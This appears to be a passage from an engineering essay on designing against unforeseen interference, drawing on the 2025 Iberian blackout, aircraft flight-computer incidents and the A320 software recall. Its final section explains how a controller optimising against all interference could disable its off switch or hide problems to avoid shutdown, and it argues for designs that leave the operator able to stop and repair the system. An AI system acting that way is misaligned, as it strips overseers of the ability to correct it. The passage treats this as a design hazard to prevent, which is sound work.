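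An automatic defence did act, disconnecting some customers. It does this when a grid's frequency falls, to restore the balance between supply and demand. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. ENTSO-E concluded that the defence, which was designed for a different kind of interference, couldn't stop this one.

Several assumptions failed together. That morning the grid had passed its standard test for the loss of any one component, but this test is of little use when one loss causes the next. The operators relied on conventional power stations to control the voltage, and some did less than the rules required. Most renewable generators ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to ordinary power, so they didn't respond to voltage. When their output fell quickly, the reactive power they absorbed fell with it.

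Who was at fault is disputed. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that its reactors worked correctly and that such fixed equipment can't replace the continuous control that generators were supposed to provide. The expert panel was not asked to assign blame, and it lists the manual switching of reactors as one cause among many. Both can be right, because faster reactors and generators that followed the rules would each have helped.

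### Interference that nobody listed

The procedure has a weakness at step 2, because a designer can't work out a deadline for interference that nobody has thought of. Doing the later steps carefully doesn't fix this.

Testing doesn't solve the problem either. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently and injured more than 100 people. A faulty unit had sent false spikes in a reading of the aircraft's angle to the airflow, and two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart made the flight computers respond as if the aircraft were stalling. Astronomy reports that this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours. Testing for that many hours before the aircraft entered service would have required 100 simulators to run day and night for 32 years.

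Yet people had at least partly foreseen both of the 2025 events. Aviation authorities had published guidance on bit flips, and voltage control is an old problem for grid operators. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable generators and was waiting for approval to change the rules. In both cases, the protection against a known kind of interference had stopped working, or had never worked as well as people assumed.

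This makes a strong case for monitoring the assumptions. The A380 software that Daniels describes counted corrupted data, and engineers can compare that count with the rate they assumed. A live display of missing reactive power would have shown Spanish operators, while they could still act, that generators weren't doing what the plan relied on. For the motor controller, the manufacturer could record how long real drivers take to brake. If many take 1.5 seconds, the deadline falls to about 150 milliseconds. But somebody has to write an assumption down before anyone can monitor it, so monitoring doesn't help with assumptions nobody knew they were making.

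A response that puts the system in a safe state can work even against causes that nobody listed. The motor's monitor can cut the power when there is too much torque, whatever the cause. However, a safe state for one part can endanger the whole. The Spanish generators that disconnected were each protecting themselves, but together their disconnections brought down the grid. The safe state can also depend on operating conditions. Cutting the power to a common type of electric motor works well at low speed, but at high speed the spinning magnets can produce a higher voltage than the battery's and brake the car unexpectedly. At high speed, engineers instead connect the motor's windings to each other, which causes little drag at that speed but a lot at low speed. An incorrect speed measurement can therefore make the controller switch to the wrong state.

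People or neighbouring systems may be able to deal with an unexpected problem if there is time. A driver can stop a slowly creeping car, for example. Spain restarted its grid with electricity from France and Morocco, but the lines to both countries had disconnected during the collapse, so this help could only shorten the blackout, not prevent it. A designer who counts on outside help has to allow for the helper's reaction time and check that the same event won't cut off the helper.

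Extra margin helps when interference of a known type is stronger than expected, or when the response is a little slower than expected. Spain's upper voltage limit was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. ENTSO-E lists the small gap between Spain's limit and the voltage at which generators disconnect as one of the causes of the blackout.

Extra margin of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another, though. Heavy spinning generators give a grid inertia, which slows changes in frequency but does little to steady voltage. The problem that day was voltage. Spain had more inertia than ENTSO-E recommends, according to Red Eléctrica, and the expert panel found that even much more would not have kept the peninsula's grid synchronized with Europe's.

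None of these responses makes an incomplete list complete. The most widely useful is probably a state that is safe whatever the cause, if the system has one. An aircraft in flight, unlike a parked car, has no such state, so its designers have to rely more on margin and on people who can repair what they overlooked.

### Shutdown and repair by the rightful operator

The A320 recall itself changed how a control system worked from outside. Airbus instructed mechanics to cut the power to one ELAC while they loaded older software onto the other, check the part number, and then repeat the process with the two computers swapped. A flight computer that defended itself against every outside change would have resisted the new software load.

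The rightful operator sets the system's purpose, so the operator's shutdowns and repairs are not interference, but the designer has to build this into the system explicitly. Suppose the designer asks for a strategy that keeps the water below the tank's rim whatever anybody does. When the controller is off, the drain stays closed and a hose can flood the tank. If "whatever anybody does" includes the operator switching the controller off, every strategy that leaves the off switch working fails this requirement. A program searching for a strategy that meets the requirement will therefore choose one that disables the switch, if it can find one.

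A designer can prevent this in two ways. One is to leave the operator's actions off the list of interference, so that the controller plans no defence against them. The other is to count any state that follows an authorised shutdown as acceptable, even if the tank then overflows. Leaving the operator off the list isn't enough if the controller still gains by staying on. If a shutdown lets in water that counts against the controller, a search may still favour strategies that make shutdown less likely, for instance by hiding a problem that would lead the owner to switch the controller off.

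The main reason for this exclusion is that the designer's list of interference will be incomplete. When something unforeseen happens, the operator may be the only one who can stop the system and correct it. The people who fixed the A320s and the staff who took Muleshoe's hacked machine offline both intervened in this way. If a system resists its operator, mistakes in its design may never be corrected, including mistakes in its rules for recognising an attack.

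An intruder can pretend to be the operator by sending commands with a stolen password, and the system cannot detect this interference. The designer can limit the damage by treating different commands differently. Stopping the system should be easy, because a false stop usually does limited harm if the system has a safe state. Changing its software should be hard, and might require a cryptographic signature and a person at the machine. For example, an emergency stop button next to a factory robot works without a password, so anyone nearby can halt production, but nobody can use the button to move the robot's arm.

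Some machines are dangerous to stop at once. A driver who presses the car's power button at motorway speed still needs steering and brakes. The designer can specify a short shutdown sequence that keeps these working until the car has stopped, but the designer and the operator should fix the sequence and its maximum length in advance. If the controller determined when it was safe to stop, a fault in the controller could postpone the shutdown forever.
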